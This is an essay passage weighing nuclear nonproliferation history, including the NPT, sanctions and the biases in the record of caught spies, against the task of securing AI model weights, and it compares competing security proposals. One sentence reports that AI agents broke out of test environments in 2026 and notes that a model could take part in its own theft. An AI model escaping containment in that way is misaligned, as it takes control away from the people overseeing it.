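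Nobody has managed to measure how much each part contributed. No country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, but this record may overstate the treaty's effect because countries that did not want a bomb were also the readiest to sign. The CSIS sequel, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, finds that statistical studies disagree and discusses whether the treaty's effect can be determined at all.

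Secrecy and export controls probably still helped the political effort by giving it more time. If a state could have bought a bomb in a year, its allies would have had little time to talk it out of doing so. South Korea and Taiwan had weapons programmes that American pressure helped to end, and pressure works better on a programme that is years from finishing.

It is hard to see what could do for AI what the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons. A country that signed the treaty gave up a weapon it hoped never to use, and could still have nuclear power. Advanced AI is useful every day in offices, hospitals and armies, so hardly any government would agree to do without it. A more realistic aim would be to persuade governments not to steal it.

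The September 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets through hacking is a discouraging precedent. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

Sharing technology might work better. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, finds that offers of civil nuclear technology helped persuade states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, finds that lasting cooperation was the most likely to succeed, while some of the best-known forms of coercion were the most likely to backfire. The AI equivalent would be dependable access to the best models for countries that agreed to protect them and not steal them.

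American policy in 2026 has made such an offer less believable. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign user, inside or outside the United States. It made no exception for allies. A government that had built its services on those models learned that the United States could take them away in a day, which gave it a good reason to want its own weights.

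Sanctions might deter some thieves. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has kept countries from starting weapons programmes, although sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way. The threat works best on states that depend on the United States for trade or protection. By that logic, sanctions would be more likely to discourage a small ally from stealing weights than China, the country American officials worry about most.

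A norm against stealing or spreading dangerous models would take time to form, and the nuclear norm drew on the shock of Hiroshima. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* cautions that this shock did not by itself convince leaders that they had to stop the bomb from spreading. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) is more hopeful and presents the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned a taboo into an institution as a model for AI. But that model is under strain, and in 2026 the treaty's members ended their third review conference in a row without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

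### The thefts nobody knows about

Almost everything in the public record concerns people who were caught, often by luck. Venona depended on a Soviet printing shortcut, and the inspections in Iraq depended on Iraq's defeat in war. Robichaud says the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. He thinks a careful cheat with enough patience would probably succeed.

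A record like this makes thieves look more careless than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that there were 50 careless thieves and 50 careful ones, and that investigators caught 40 of the careless and five of the careful. Someone studying the 45 known cases would conclude that nearly nine in ten thieves were careless, though only half were. They might then recommend security measures suited to thieves as careless as Linwei Ding.

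A smuggling network that helped a state build a bomb would probably be discovered eventually, because the bomb would be, though this has sometimes taken a long time. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and its president disclosed them only in 1993. No comparable event would reveal the theft of a model. Brundage notes that a company might suffer a breach that the public never hears about, which could harm users and national security without harming the company.

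Miller describes a bias in the other direction. If the threat of sanctions deters every country that fears them, only countries that don't fear them will start a programme. Sanctions will then seem to fail nearly every time anyone imposes them, even though the threat has worked. The history of security could be biased in the same way. A spy who gives up on a well-guarded laboratory leaves no case for a historian to study, so the record contains mostly places where security was bad.

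Nobody knows how large either of the two biases is, so they cannot be assumed to cancel out. The known cases therefore show what can happen but are poor evidence of how often it does. Khan's time at FDO shows that a contractor can be the weak point of a secret project. An AI company cannot infer from it whether contractors are a bigger danger than its own staff, and would be unwise to divide its security budget according to how often each appears in nuclear history.

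### Weapons laboratories and AI companies

Los Alamos belonged to a state that wanted its work kept secret and had written laws to protect it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who comes up with it. An AI company's methods are secret only because the company chooses not to disclose them, and it has to satisfy investors as well as protect its files.

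Unlike a weapons laboratory, an AI company also has customers, and it may have to check who they are. More than a billion people use AI, and the companies that serve them have to keep copies of their models running day and night on many machines. When the June order arrived, Anthropic switched the two models off for everyone because, according to Khawam, it had no way to check each user's nationality in real time.

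Brundage thinks this difference matters less than it appears to. Nuclear weapons also have to be ready for use at short notice, and the armed forces have still kept them guarded. He also points to the private keys used to certify the identity of websites. A thief could do billions of dollars of damage with the most important of these, yet the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe while much of the world relies on them online. The comparison is useful, but it makes weights look easier to protect than they are, because a key is tiny and can stay inside one locked device, whereas a company has to load its weights onto many chips in several data centres.

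Urenco's contractors, such as FDO, are probably a better precedent for AI companies than the Manhattan Project. FDO was a business working on a technology with a legitimate civilian use, and its managers found the official secrecy rules easy to overlook. Unlike many AI companies, however, it did not let customers use its technology over the internet.

The biggest difference from the nuclear case is that AI developers lawfully publish strong models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, describes open-weight models as surging in popularity, although the leading American companies have traditionally kept their weights private. No government ever let a company post a working bomb design, but in the United States it is unsettled whether the government could forbid publishing the AI equivalent. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights count as constitutionally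 protected speech, and wants any licensing system to include speech protections in case they do.

In 1979 the American government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had put together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had published similar information. Even with the country's strictest secrecy law, it could not suppress information that several people had worked out for themselves.

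In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments. This threat has no nuclear counterpart, because a warhead cannot take part in its own theft.

### Whether to demand nuclear-grade security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI secrets like nuclear ones in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted data centres to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers to work in rooms built for classified work, and everyone involved to be strictly vetted. He thought only the government could provide protection on this scale. He also considered protecting algorithmic insights at least as urgent as protecting weights, because the leading companies were already developing the methods that would matter most.

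Aschenbrenner argued for secrecy with an example from 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist got the measurement wrong, and Germany turned to heavy water, which was scarce. The example supports secrecy less than it seems to, because another German scientist had spotted the mistake, and some historians think the army chose heavy water because pure graphite would have cost too much.

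Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw on a different part of nuclear history in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They recommend tracking advanced chips much as governments track uranium, and securing weights so that terrorists and other rogue groups cannot get them. Between great powers, they rely on deterrence, in which a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They oppose a secret crash programme like the Manhattan Project because rivals would see it coming and feel threatened.

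These two plans would require very different levels of security. Keeping weights from a terrorist group might take level 3 or 4 on RAND's scale. Aschenbrenner wants to keep both weights and insights from China, which would take level 5, which RAND thought no organisation could reach in 2024.

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. This is a fair criticism of plans for an international AI inspectorate, but it applies less to protecting model weights, which a company would have good reason to do even if nuclear weapons had never existed.

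Others accept the aim but doubt that anyone can achieve it. Brundage calls them "security doomers" and takes their case seriously. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the American government's personnel office, and the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz despite Iran's efforts to protect it, so handing AI security to a government would not guarantee success. The doubters also object that security can slow research. If a security measure halved a company's pace of research, its rivals would overtake it within months, and the weights it was guarding would no longer be the best.

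Brundage's priority is to guard the best models' weights even if many algorithmic secrets leak, which puts him between Aschenbrenner and the doubters. He would accept imperfect security as long as stealing a model costs much more than building an equivalent one. The attack on Natanz reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and he expected training a single model to cost more than that before long. Even a very expensive theft could then cost less than training a model. He also wants governments to pay for some of the security research, so that each company does not have to invent its own defences. This has a nuclear precedent in the United States helping Russia secure its weapons at the end of the Cold War, because nobody gained from leaving them unsecured.

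Brundage's plan holds up better than Aschenbrenner's where the nuclear analogy is weak. Aschenbrenner's depends on keeping secrets in an industry where people change jobs freely and rivals keep making the same discoveries, the conditions under which nuclear secrecy did worst. Under Brundage's plan, only a large file has to stay in a few buildings. Even if Kemp is right that capable states can build what they are not allowed to buy, protecting the file still gains whatever time a rival needs to catch up.

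That time is currently about three months for the best public model, which would justify considerable inconvenience to the few people who handle the weights, but not halving a company's research. The case for spending more is much stronger for an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks, because defenders outside the company would have nothing to match it.
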